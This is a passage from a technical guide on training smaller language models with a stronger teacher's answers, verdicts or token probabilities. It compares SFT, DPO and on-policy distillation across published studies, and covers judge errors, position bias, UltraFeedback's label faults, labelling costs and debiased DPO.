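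The team then had GPT-4 both write the SFT answers and judge the pairs. Training on the feedback gave little or no improvement over copying GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier projects had gained from feedback mainly because a model weaker than the judge wrote their SFT data. Zephyr fits this description, since GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its SFT conversations and GPT-4 rated its preference data.

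The test may also have favoured copying, because a GPT-4 judge biased towards its own outputs would reward a student that imitates GPT-4. The Claude experiment has the same weakness because Claude graded it. The win rates are not corrected for length. The results are good evidence that feedback had received too much credit, but weaker evidence of how much better copying is.

Sharma and colleagues add that verdicts may cost more than answers, because a judge has to read every candidate. At the prices assumed for the break-even estimate, writing a reference answer costs about $0.0034 and rating six answers about $0.0085, but a one-word verdict on two answers, with 1,000 input tokens, would cost $0.0025. For most projects, the difference is too small to decide which method to use.

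### When verdicts should help

Sharma and colleagues found that feedback clearly beat SFT only when the base model was strong enough and the judge was more capable than the model that wrote the SFT answers.

One experiment swapped preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B to test how much the base model matters. Llama's win rate was 45.0% after training on pairs built with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so changing the data made little difference, while the gap between the two base models was more than 20 points.

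To explain why copying can win, the team used a simplified problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by their true quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One model copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, labelled according to true quality. It fits a reward r to those labels and then shifts the student's probabilities:

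**new probability of an answer ∝ student's old probability × exp(r ÷ beta)**

With beta at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 7.4. That is a large shift if the student already writes both answers, but it does little for an excellent answer that the student almost never produces, and such answers hardly appear in the labelled pairs. Even with labels from the true ranking, the feedback model improves on the original student but stays well below the model that copied the teacher. A lower beta would move the feedback model further from the original student, but would also magnify any errors in the learned reward.

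By the same reasoning, preference labels should work better than copied answers when some of the student's samples are better than the teacher's typical answer, which is what copying trains the student to produce.

The simplified problem does not explain all the results. Its pairs contain only the student's answers, whereas each real pair included an answer from the model that generated the SFT data. When that model was GPT-4, the pairs contained many strong answers, and DPO still added little. Sharma and colleagues suggest that current base models may have little left to gain after SFT on GPT-4's answers.

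### Adding a rejected answer to the teacher's text

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) found that DPO could improve a student after further copying had stopped helping. They used 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, and no judge compared the answers. Their most successful pairs always had GPT-4's answer as the chosen one and InstructGPT's as the rejected one, on the grounds that GPT-4 wins 95.3% of such comparisons on AlpacaEval.

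The student, LLaMA 7B, first trained for one epoch on ChatGPT's answers. The table shows how often it then beat a LLaMA model trained for one epoch on GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as judge. WizardLM is a second test with 218 prompts.

| Further training | AlpacaEval | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of SFT on GPT-4's answers | 53.2% | 47.2% |
| One epoch of DPO | 58.7% | 51.9% |
| Three epochs of SFT on GPT-4's answers | 62.1% | 48.1% |
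| Three epochs of SFT, then one of DPO | 66.5% | 62.5% |

DPO did better than SFT when both ran for the same number of epochs. But on the team's hardware, an epoch of DPO took 12 hours and an epoch of SFT took four. Three epochs of SFT, which took about as long as one of DPO, did better on AlpacaEval but worse on WizardLM. DPO without any SFT beforehand won only 45.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so copying GPT-4's answers worked better as a single step.

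The last row had the most training, which could explain part of its lead, but a larger experiment makes that less likely. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, had already been trained on GPT-4's answers. More SFT on such answers left it about even with the original on AlpacaEval (49.9%), while a version trained with DPO beat the SFT version in 55.8% of comparisons. The advantage was less consistent on WizardLM, where both versions beat ChatGPT on 51.0% of prompts.

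In the main comparison by Sharma and colleagues, the feedback student was never trained on GPT-4's text, so the experiment tested whether GPT-4's verdicts could replace its answers. Xu and colleagues included a GPT-4 answer in every pair described here. They tested whether adding a worse answer teaches the student more than GPT-4's text alone, and their experiment provides no evidence about GPT-4's skill as a judge.

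The two studies also ordered training differently. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and labelled the preferences for Sharma and colleagues, DPO replaced SFT on 90% of the prompts. Xu and colleagues ran DPO after SFT on the same answers. Both results are therefore consistent with copying the teacher first and then adding DPO. Zephyr's ablation also supports this approach, since after SFT, DPO raised the model's MT-Bench score and more copying lowered it.

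Newer models show a similar gain. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) briefly trained four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students on GPT-5-Chat's answers. They then ran DPO with those answers as chosen and the original student's answers as rejected, again without a judge to label the pairs. On all four test sets, these students scored 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than students trained only by copying, on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o. The scores for copying come from an earlier paper with the same set-up. GPT-4o graded the test answers and is related to the teacher, so preference leakage is possible.

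Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut depends on the teacher being clearly better than the student. They expect it to become unreliable for students of around 72 billion parameters, whose answers may sometimes be better than the teacher's. At that point the developer needs a judge to compare the answers, because knowing which model wrote each one is no longer enough to tell which is better.

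### When the student finds the chosen answers improbable

Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, show how much the value of DPO can vary between students. Their teachers learned maths by reinforcement learning, writing 16 answers to each problem, which an automatic checker marked right or wrong. Developers normally throw these answers away and have the finished teacher write new ones for the student, but Tiwari and colleagues reused them. A correct answer can be used for SFT, and a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem make a preference pair.

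The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for students of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. The middle columns use saved answers picked at random. For the last column, the team selected answers that the teacher had given a high probability.

| Student | Untrained | SFT, new answers | SFT, saved answers | DPO, saved answers | Short SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
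| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3% | 51.0% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1% | 57.8% | 54.6% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8% | 23.2% | 18.6% | 7.2% | 17.1% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9% | 49.7% | 47.5% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 75.5% |

DPO beat SFT on saved answers for three students but did worse for Gemma and LFM2.5. With a second teacher, trained on different problems, DPO on random pairs beat SFT for only one of the five students. When the team selected the answers more carefully, DPO matched or beat SFT for most students, but Gemma's accuracy still stayed close to its untrained level.

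DPO failed on the students that gave the chosen answers the lowest probability before training. The DPO loss depends only on relative changes in probability, so such a student can lower it by making the rejected answer much less likely while still almost never writing the correct one. SFT directly raises the probability of the correct answer.

General weakness at maths could also explain Gemma's result, but it does not fit LFM2.5, which started with a higher score than Qwen2.5-1.5B and gained less from DPO. The two Qwen students also had an advantage because they belong to the teacher's model family and tend to rank answers as the teacher does. The study covered five students with one training run per setting, which is too little data to establish a threshold for other models.

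A short round of SFT before DPO largely fixed the problem. The team ran SFT on only 519 problems that the teacher had solved every time, then ran DPO on 10,378 pairs. Gemma's accuracy rose to 17.1%, from 4.3% with DPO alone on the same pairs. Copying new answers was still better for Gemma, at 23.2%. Across both teachers, all five students and five maths tests, SFT followed by DPO was 0.37 points behind copying new answers, a difference that could be chance. It also needed no new text from the teacher. The team chose its maths checkpoints using MATH500 itself, so the scores in the table are probably somewhat too high for every method.

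The checker supplied the labels here, so this is again evidence about rejected answers rather than a teacher's judgement. Before any DPO project, a developer can run the same diagnostic by measuring the student's average log-probability per token on a sample of chosen answers. If it is much lower than on the student's own text, SFT should come first.

### Training on the teacher's token probabilities

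On-policy distillation gives the student more detailed guidance than either copied answers or verdicts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In the common light version, which *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes, each token the student wrote gets this score:

**token score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)**

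Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and the student learns to use that token less often in that position. DPO has only one label for each pair of answers, which doesn't show which tokens made one answer preferable to the other.

The method needs a teacher that can report probabilities for text it did not write, and normally one that shares the student's tokenizer. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest closed models for web tasks usually offer neither. The teacher is most often an open-weight model from the student's family, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* works on removing the need for a shared tokenizer.

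Large developers have adopted on-policy distillation. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the models trained this way. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the method reproduced Qwen3's result, matching reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* that the method can often outperform training on fixed text with much less data.

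Sampling fresh answers from the student during training is not always worth the extra computation. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared standard on-policy distillation with a version that reuses student answers sampled once before training. The reused answers gave better results for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems rose from 9.0% to 26.2% with fresh answers and to 39.8% with reused ones. The teacher scored 47.5%.

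Fresh answers helped mainly when student and teacher already agreed closely on which tokens were likely. Otherwise the student's answers tended to grow longer during training and drift into text where the teacher's probabilities were a poor guide. Running SFT on the teacher's answers first lowered final accuracy in both student-teacher pairs where Zhao and colleagues tried it. Their students could already follow instructions, so this does not contradict the benefit of SFT for a base model such as Gemma that has not been trained to do so.

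Direct comparisons with DPO are scarce, and Zhao and colleagues did not include one. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a small student averaged 42.0 on six benchmarks after SFT, 42.2 after copying the teacher's answers, 42.5 after a basic form of token-level distillation and 42.7 after DPO. The paper's own method scored 43.4 and the teacher 64.2. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of which student users would prefer.

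Chen and colleagues compared DPO with Generative Adversarial Distillation, an on-policy method that needs only the teacher's text. It trains a second network to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that resemble the teacher's. DPO equalled or beat it in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, and took about four hours instead of 40 to train a 7-billion-parameter student. This is a good result for DPO when the teacher is closed, but it does not show how DPO compares with training on token probabilities.

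A student trained on the teacher's token probabilities learns how the teacher writes, including any habits the teacher would mark down when judging answers. Some methods instead use the teacher's probability of preferring one answer to another. In *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), a Gemma student trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.0%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO.

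### Choosing a method

The table combines these results. The case for DPO on verdicts alone has the least direct support because it rests mainly on Sharma and colleagues' simplified problem and the narrow tasks where an outside signal helped.

| Access to the teacher | Student | Task | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | A base model, or one that gives the teacher's answers a low probability | General requests, or maths and code | SFT |
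| Written answers | No longer improves from copying, but still clearly weaker than the teacher | General requests | SFT, then DPO with the teacher's answers as chosen |
| Verdicts | Sometimes writes better answers than the teacher's typical one | Narrow tasks where judging is easier than writing, or an outside signal can help | DPO on the student's own answers |
| Saved answers, right and wrong | Gives the correct answers a reasonable probability | Maths and code with an automatic checker | DPO, with a short round of SFT first if in doubt |
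| Token probabilities and a shared tokenizer | Already follows instructions | Long reasoning | Token-level distillation, reusing the student's answers if the two models' likely tokens differ |

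## Collecting the teacher's verdicts and measuring their errors

A developer who trains on verdicts needs thousands of them, and some will be wrong. The number of errors depends on how the request is worded, how hard the task is for the teacher, and what the developer does with doubtful pairs.

### Scores, comparisons and yes-or-no questions

The teacher can score each answer, choose the better of two, or reply to yes-or-no questions about each answer. In the third format, the developer combines the replies into a score. The table shows how many calls each format needs to label four answers to one prompt.

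| Format | Calls for four answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score, one answer per call | 4 | The teacher may be stricter in one call than in another |
| Scores for all four answers in one call | 1 | The order of the answers can affect the scores |
| Direct comparison of every pair | 6, or 12 with both orders | The order matters, and costs rise quickly with more answers |
| Yes-or-no questions, one answer per call | 4 | Few possible scores, so many ties |

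Comparisons suit qualities that are hard to score, which is why the humour experiment with Llama 2 70B used them. But comparing every pair in a set of k answers takes k(k − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, or 28 for eight answers. Scoring large sets takes fewer judgements and shows how far apart two answers are, so the developer can drop pairs whose scores are too close.

### How UltraFeedback's labels were made

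UltraFeedback, the source of Zephyr's preference data, contains two kinds of score for the same answers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including real ChatGPT conversations and questions designed to provoke false answers. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, which gave about 256,000 answers. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would not be consistently associated with good or bad answers.

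GPT-4 then rated every answer in two ways:

- **Aspect ratings:** GPT-4 saw all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for every score.
- **Overall score:** GPT-4 saw one answer at a time, wrote a critique with advice on improving it, and gave a single score of up to 10.

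Cui and colleagues compared the two by training a reward model on each, together with other public data, and testing how well it predicted human choices. The models' accuracy differed by no more than about one percentage point on three of the four test sets. On the fourth, the model trained on aspect ratings was right 65.2% of the time and the other 62.0%. Rating separate aspects may have helped, or seeing the four answers side by side may have kept the teacher's scoring consistent. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

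DPO gives a similar result. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Its average benchmark score was 56.8 before DPO, 60.3 after training on UltraFeedback's overall scores and 61.0 after training on the average of its aspect ratings. The best human-labelled dataset gave 58.1.

The datasets in that last comparison also differ in their prompts and answers, so it does not show that GPT-4 labels better than people. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it has both a human-labelled and a GPT-4-labelled set. The student scored 56.2 when trained on the human labels and 56.9 when trained on GPT-4's, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large and neither score is far from the starting score.

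Newer datasets have outperformed UltraFeedback. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on five open preference datasets with identical settings. UltraFeedback raised the average score over 14 benchmarks by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen, while the data Ai2 assembled for Tülu 3 raised it by 3.9 and 3.0.

### Faults in UltraFeedback

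Staff at Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, found the best-known fault when they sorted the chosen answers by rating and read the top ones. In the notes to Argilla's Notus model, dvilasuero writes that many had a very high overall score, usually 10, but a highly negative critique. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

These errors were especially harmful because of how developers built the pairs. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the common two-answer version of the dataset uses the answer with the highest GPT-4 score as the chosen one. A bad answer wrongly scored 10 would therefore almost always become the chosen answer.

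Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average aspect ratings, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The 2,000 faulty examples can explain changes in at most 3% of prompts. For most of the rest, GPT-4's two sets of ratings must have put different answers first, or tied. Two random picks from four answers would agree 25% of the time, so agreement of about 50% is unimpressive for one judge rating the same answers twice. Many of the changes were probably between answers of similar quality, since the choice of rating made only a 0.7-point difference in the Tülu 2 experiment, which used a version of the dataset that Argilla had cleaned by hand.

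UltraFeedback also includes every prompt from TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) noticed this while building Tülu 2 and, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, left out TruthfulQA results for all models trained on UltraFeedback.

The overlap may have mattered less than they feared. Their 2024 experiments used a version without the TruthfulQA prompts, and training on the averaged ratings still raised the student's TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 69.3. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone gave 55.7, but this is weaker evidence than the first result because the training set was small. Developers should still remove the prompts, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of a gain is real.

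A more general problem is that many labels may simply be wrong. Djuhera and colleagues scored the chosen and rejected answers with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and three similar datasets. This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes. If the labels and the reward model were each right 85% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs:

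**agreement = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745**

If they share biases, such as a liking for long answers, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

Reducing four ratings to one label also involves a value judgement. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis of UltraFeedback, points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, choosing a label means prioritising one of them. Simple averaging can also hide serious faults. An answer rated 5 on three aspects and 1 on truthfulness averages 4.0, which beats an answer rated 4, 4, 4 and 3.

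### A rubric that gives wrong answers zero

Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by making correctness a condition for any credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write short feedback on pupils' wrong answers to multiple-choice maths questions. GPT-4 judged each piece of feedback on five points, each worth 0 or 1:

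- **Correct (C):** It contains no false statements and is relevant to the question and the pupil's answer.
- **Not revealing (R):** It does not give away the answer.
- **Suggestion (S):** It offers advice that leads towards the right answer.
- **Diagnosis (D):** It correctly identifies the pupil's mistake.
- **Positive (P):** It has an encouraging tone.

The score is:

**score = C × (C + R + S + D + P) ÷ 5**

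In one example, Emma works 36 hours a week, and the pupil must write this as a fraction of the week in its simplest form. The right answer is 3/14, but the pupil stops at 18/84. The feedback reads, "It looks like you have simplified, but not fully." GPT-4 labelled the feedback as correct, as not revealing the answer and as properly diagnosing the error, but as offering no suggestion or encouragement. The score is 1 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6. The first 1 is the mark for correctness, so false feedback would have scored 0.

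While developing the prompt, the team found that yes-or-no questions worked better than a formal rubric or a graded scale. GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked whether the feedback made any incorrect statements than when asked whether it was correct, so the team asked the negative question and reversed the answer. The team gives no figures for these comparisons, so other developers should test the wording on their own task.

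Each wrong answer had four pieces of feedback, one from a teacher and three from OpenAI models, which made six possible pairs. The team dropped pairs with equal scores, so feedback scoring 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 gave five pairs.

### What GPT-4 missed

The researchers checked GPT-4's labels on 80 pieces of feedback against annotations by one of their team and by a graduate student with teaching experience.

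| Label | GPT-4's accuracy against the two people | Agreement between the two people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77% | 0.53 |
| Not revealing | 91% | 0.46 |
| Suggestion | 73% | 0.35 |
| Diagnosis | 68% | 0.53 |
| Positive | 72% | 0.29 |

The low kappa for tone suggests that people disagree about what counts as encouraging, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors on tone are matters of taste. Errors in the correctness label are more serious because that label can reduce the whole score to zero. If the label is right 77% of the time and errors are independent, GPT-4 labels both answers in a pair correctly only 59% of the time. Some, but not all, of these errors reverse which answer is preferred.

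GPT-4 tended to accept feedback that sounded convincing, especially when checking it required a calculation. One question asked for the total reduction when a shop takes 20% off a jacket and a loyalty card takes off a further 10%. The right answer is 28%, and the pupil answered 8%. The feedback suggested that the pupil had added the two discounts, and GPT-4 marked this feedback as correct even though adding them gives 30%.

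Despite these errors, training on the labels helped. GPT-4 scored all the feedback in the table below.

| Writer of the feedback | Correct | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 63% | 0.49 |
| After SFT on teachers' feedback | 65% | 0.49 |
| After DPO on pairs scored by GPT-4 | 70% | 0.65 |
| After DPO on those pairs and mismatched feedback | 77% | 0.71 |
| Human teachers | 91% | 0.73 |
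| GPT-4 | 95% | 0.94 |

Teachers had written the mismatched feedback for a different wrong answer or a different question. It served as the rejected response in each pair, with the matching teacher feedback as the chosen one. These pairs produced most of the improvement in correctness, even though GPT-4 did not have to judge them.

The student model scored 0.71, close to the human teachers' 0.73, but it was wrong far more often. It made up for this by offering suggestions and encouragement, which the teachers did not know would be marked. GPT-4's score of 0.94 is probably too high. Scarlatos and colleagues note that GPT-4 was grading its own work and often avoided mistakes by being vague about the pupil's error.

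### Position bias and ties

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, cite earlier evidence that model judges tend to prefer the first answer. The usual check is an order-swap test:

1. Ask the teacher to compare answer A with answer B, with A first.
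2. Ask again in a new call, with B first.
3. Keep the pair if the teacher chooses the same answer both times.
4. Otherwise, treat it as a tie and drop it, or send it to a person.

Asking the judge only once, with the answers in random order, takes fewer calls. Cui and colleagues did this when comparing finished models. Over many prompts, random order favours neither model, so it is enough for estimating a win rate. But the student learns from each training label. If position decides 20% of verdicts, random order leaves about 10% of labels contradicting the judge's own preference, whereas the swap test removes those pairs.

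Consistency is a minimum requirement for a verdict, but passing the test does not show that the verdict is accurate. A judge that guesses at random will pick the same answer twice half of the time, and a judge that always prefers the longer answer will do so every time.

Scoring each answer in a separate call avoids position bias because each call contains only one answer. If the teacher scores several answers together, the developer can shuffle them and average each answer's scores over two or three orders.

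Model judges also declare fewer ties than people do. When Cui and colleagues compared verdicts on the same pairs from one test set, people called 17.6% of them ties, GPT-4 8.8% and Claude 3 Sonnet 1.4%. A judge that must always pick a winner will sometimes prefer one of two equally good responses. Allowing ties, or requiring a minimum gap between scores as the LLM-jp-4 team did, keeps many of these unfounded preferences out of the training data. Standard DPO cannot use ties, so tied pairs are dropped.

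### The cost of a thousand pairs

Dropping pairs raises the cost of the ones that remain:

**cost per 1,000 usable pairs = 1,000 × calls per pair × cost per call ÷ share of pairs kept**

The table uses the token prices assumed for the break-even estimate. The token counts and the share of pairs kept are also assumptions.

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Cost per call | Share kept | Cost per 1,000 usable pairs |
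|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict, one order | 1 | $0.0025 | 100% | $2.50 |
| One-word verdict, both orders | 2 | $0.0025 | 80% | $6.25 |
| Verdict with a short reason, both orders | 2 | $0.0040 | 80% | $10.00 |
| Five yes-or-no questions with reasons | 2 | $0.0045 | 70% | $12.86 |

The last row assumes the developer uses each answer in only one pair. With four answers per prompt, the same scores can provide up to six pairs, which lowers the cost per pair. A teacher that reasons at length before its verdict costs much more. For example, an extra 2,000 output tokens per call would add $50 per thousand usable pairs to the third row.

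Human labels are still the largest expense. At an assumed $1 per comparison, human checks on 20% of a thousand pairs would cost $200. For most projects, it makes sense to pay for the teacher to judge each pair in both orders and give a short reason, and to save human time for the pairs where it matters most.

### Measuring the teacher's accuracy

The most common way to measure a teacher's errors is to check how often its verdicts match people's, but people also disagree with each other. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with each other (55–58%), and with their majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Because ties were allowed, random guessing would give about 33%.

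Overall agreement can hide errors in opposite directions. The next table shows how often GPT-4 and the majority of the students preferred the team's trained model to its opponent.

| Test set | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

If the human verdicts are right, GPT-4 was 11 points too low on Evol-Instruct and 15 points too high on UltraChat, although the averages are only three points apart. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each kind of task.

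Pairs with a known right answer avoid human disagreement. RewardBench, the first widely used test of this kind for reward models, has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some of its coding pairs contain a working program and a buggy one.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with new human-written prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Outside the ties category, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four.

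That format explains some of the drop. Random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If a judge is right in 90% of two-way comparisons and its errors are independent, it would prefer the right answer to all three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). So a RewardBench 2 score doesn't measure the share of training pairs that a teacher would label correctly.

A reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee a better student. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after training. In the 2024 experiments by Ivison and colleagues, adding more training data raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the student trained with it by reinforcement learning averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the student trained with the original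 reward model. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with results after training, which makes RewardBench 2 a better guide than RewardBench.

The most useful test is a small set of prompts from the developer's own task, each with a verified right answer and a plausible wrong one, ideally of similar length. If the teacher picks the right answer in 80% of 200 such pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5 points either way. With 100 pairs it is about 8 points, so a project covering several domains needs at least 100 to 200 pairs in each.

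### Errors on problems the teacher can't solve

Checking an answer often requires much of the knowledge needed to produce it. A teacher that can solve a maths problem can compare each candidate's result with its own, but otherwise it has to rely on signs such as confidence, tidy layout or familiar wording, which wrong answers can also have.

Suppose the teacher always recognises the right answer to problems it can solve and guesses on the rest. If it can solve a share s of the problems, its accuracy on pairs is:

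**accuracy = s + (1 − s) ÷ 2**

A teacher that solves 90% of the problems labels 95% of pairs correctly, while one that solves 40% labels only 70% correctly. Accuracy can be even lower if the wrong answer contains the same mistake the teacher would make, because the teacher will then confidently prefer that answer.

The evidence fits this explanation. GPT-4's mistakes about maths feedback mostly involved calculations. In the study by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 and people broadly agreed on writing and question answering but differed on coding, maths and logic. When an expert worked out the right answers to those problems, the results closely matched the people's verdicts, not GPT-4's. Current models can easily do the arithmetic that GPT-4 got wrong, so their errors will appear in harder problems.

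A developer can find the risky prompts by having the teacher answer each one several times before it judges any responses. If its answers to a prompt disagree, the teacher probably can't answer that prompt reliably. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that it can, because a teacher can make the same mistake every time.

### Correcting the labels

A teacher given a reference answer does not have to solve the problem, but it sometimes still has to reason about the response it is judging. Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct answer and a worked solution, but it got 23% of correctness labels wrong because it also had to work out how the pupil had gone wrong. References work best when the developer only needs to know whether two final answers match.

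For code, unit tests can run each program and check its output. For maths, an automatic checker can compare final results, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their teachers' saved answers. These labels don't depend on the teacher's judgement, but they cover only what the test checks. A program can pass its tests and still be hard to read or unsafe. One solution is to run the tests first and use the teacher only to choose between two programs that both pass.

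A second model can help to filter the pairs. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model and ratings of prompt quality to select pairs from five datasets. Their selection was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and gave better results on key benchmarks. Filtering on either signal alone was not enough. If the second model has the same bias as the teacher, the filter may keep pairs that the teacher labelled wrongly.

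Human reviewers can judge the cases that remain doubtful, such as pairs that fail the order-swap test, pairs on which two judges disagree, and prompts the teacher answers inconsistently. If 15% of 10,000 pairs fall into these groups, reviewers need to check 1,500. One expert may be more useful than several non-experts when the question has a right answer, but for matters of taste, a majority of three is safer than a single opinion.

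The developer should also have people label a random sample, which can be used to estimate the teacher's overall error rate and to correct the training. The doubtful cases alone would overstate that rate because they contain more errors than the rest.

### Removing bias with a small human-labelled set

Xia and colleagues use such a sample to estimate how the teacher's errors distort the DPO loss. The same principle applies to a simple percentage. Suppose the teacher prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People label 500 of those pairs and prefer the longer answer in 55% of them, while the teacher prefers it in 70% of the same 500. The teacher's bias is about 15 points, and subtracting it from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55% for the whole set.

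Debiased DPO applies the same subtraction to the training loss:

**corrected loss = average loss with the teacher's labels − average of [w × (loss with the teacher's label − loss with the human label)]**

The first average covers the large set labelled by the teacher, and the second covers the small set labelled by both the teacher and a person. Where the two labels agree, the two losses are equal and the correction is zero. Where they disagree, the difference between the losses equals the DPO margin in favour of the person's choice, so subtracting it pushes the student towards that answer.

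The weight w matters only if the two sets contain answers from different models. It makes an answer count for more if the model behind the large set was more likely to write it than the model behind the other set. The weights can become extreme for long answers. If one model gives each of 300 tokens a probability 2% higher than the other does, the ratio for the whole answer is about 380. The simplest way to avoid this is to have people label a random part of the large set, so that w is 1 for every pair.

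The theory also shows how many human labels are needed. If the teacher and people disagree on a share ν of pairs, and people label n pairs, one part of the student's remaining error is proportional to √(ν ÷ n). A teacher that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs therefore needs a third as many human labels as one that disagrees on 30% to keep that part equally small. The other parts depend on the number of teacher labels and on how accurately the developer can estimate w.

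For most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels and flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor teacher. They then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. The students had 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. In the last row of the table, the errors came from a real weak teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, and the much larger Qwen3-30B provided labels in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

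| Task and source of errors | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak teacher | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The figures are win rates. The summaries and dialogues were sampled at a low temperature, which makes the output less random. The film reviews were judged against the student's output before DPO and the other outputs against reference answers, so the rows aren't comparable.

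The correction helped in every case, but it closed less of the gap when the errors came from a real model. Random flips are an easier test because they follow no pattern. A real teacher makes systematic errors, such as favouring long answers or failing on hard problems, and a small human sample may contain few examples of each. The results also do not include a student trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels, so there is no way to tell how much the teacher's labels on the other 80% contributed.

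Xia and colleagues propose a second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, which directly estimates how often people would prefer the student's answers to the reference model's. It makes fewer assumptions about preferences but has to sample new answers throughout training. In a test with a real model as the weaker annotator, it raised the win rate for summaries from 77.6% to only 79.0%, or to 82.4% with extra weight on the trusted labels. For a project that already uses DPO, the first method is simpler and has better results.

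### Terms of use

The teacher's verdicts are outputs, just like its written answers, so a provider's restrictions on training with outputs can apply to verdicts too. These restrictions include the OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama terms that the LLM-jp-4 team worked around.

Developers who plan to release or sell a student should check the terms of every model that wrote or rated the data, even when the dataset itself has a permissive licence, as UltraFeedback does. They should also keep a copy of the terms that applied when they collected the labels. Using an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence avoids most of these licensing problems.

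## Choosing which responses to compare

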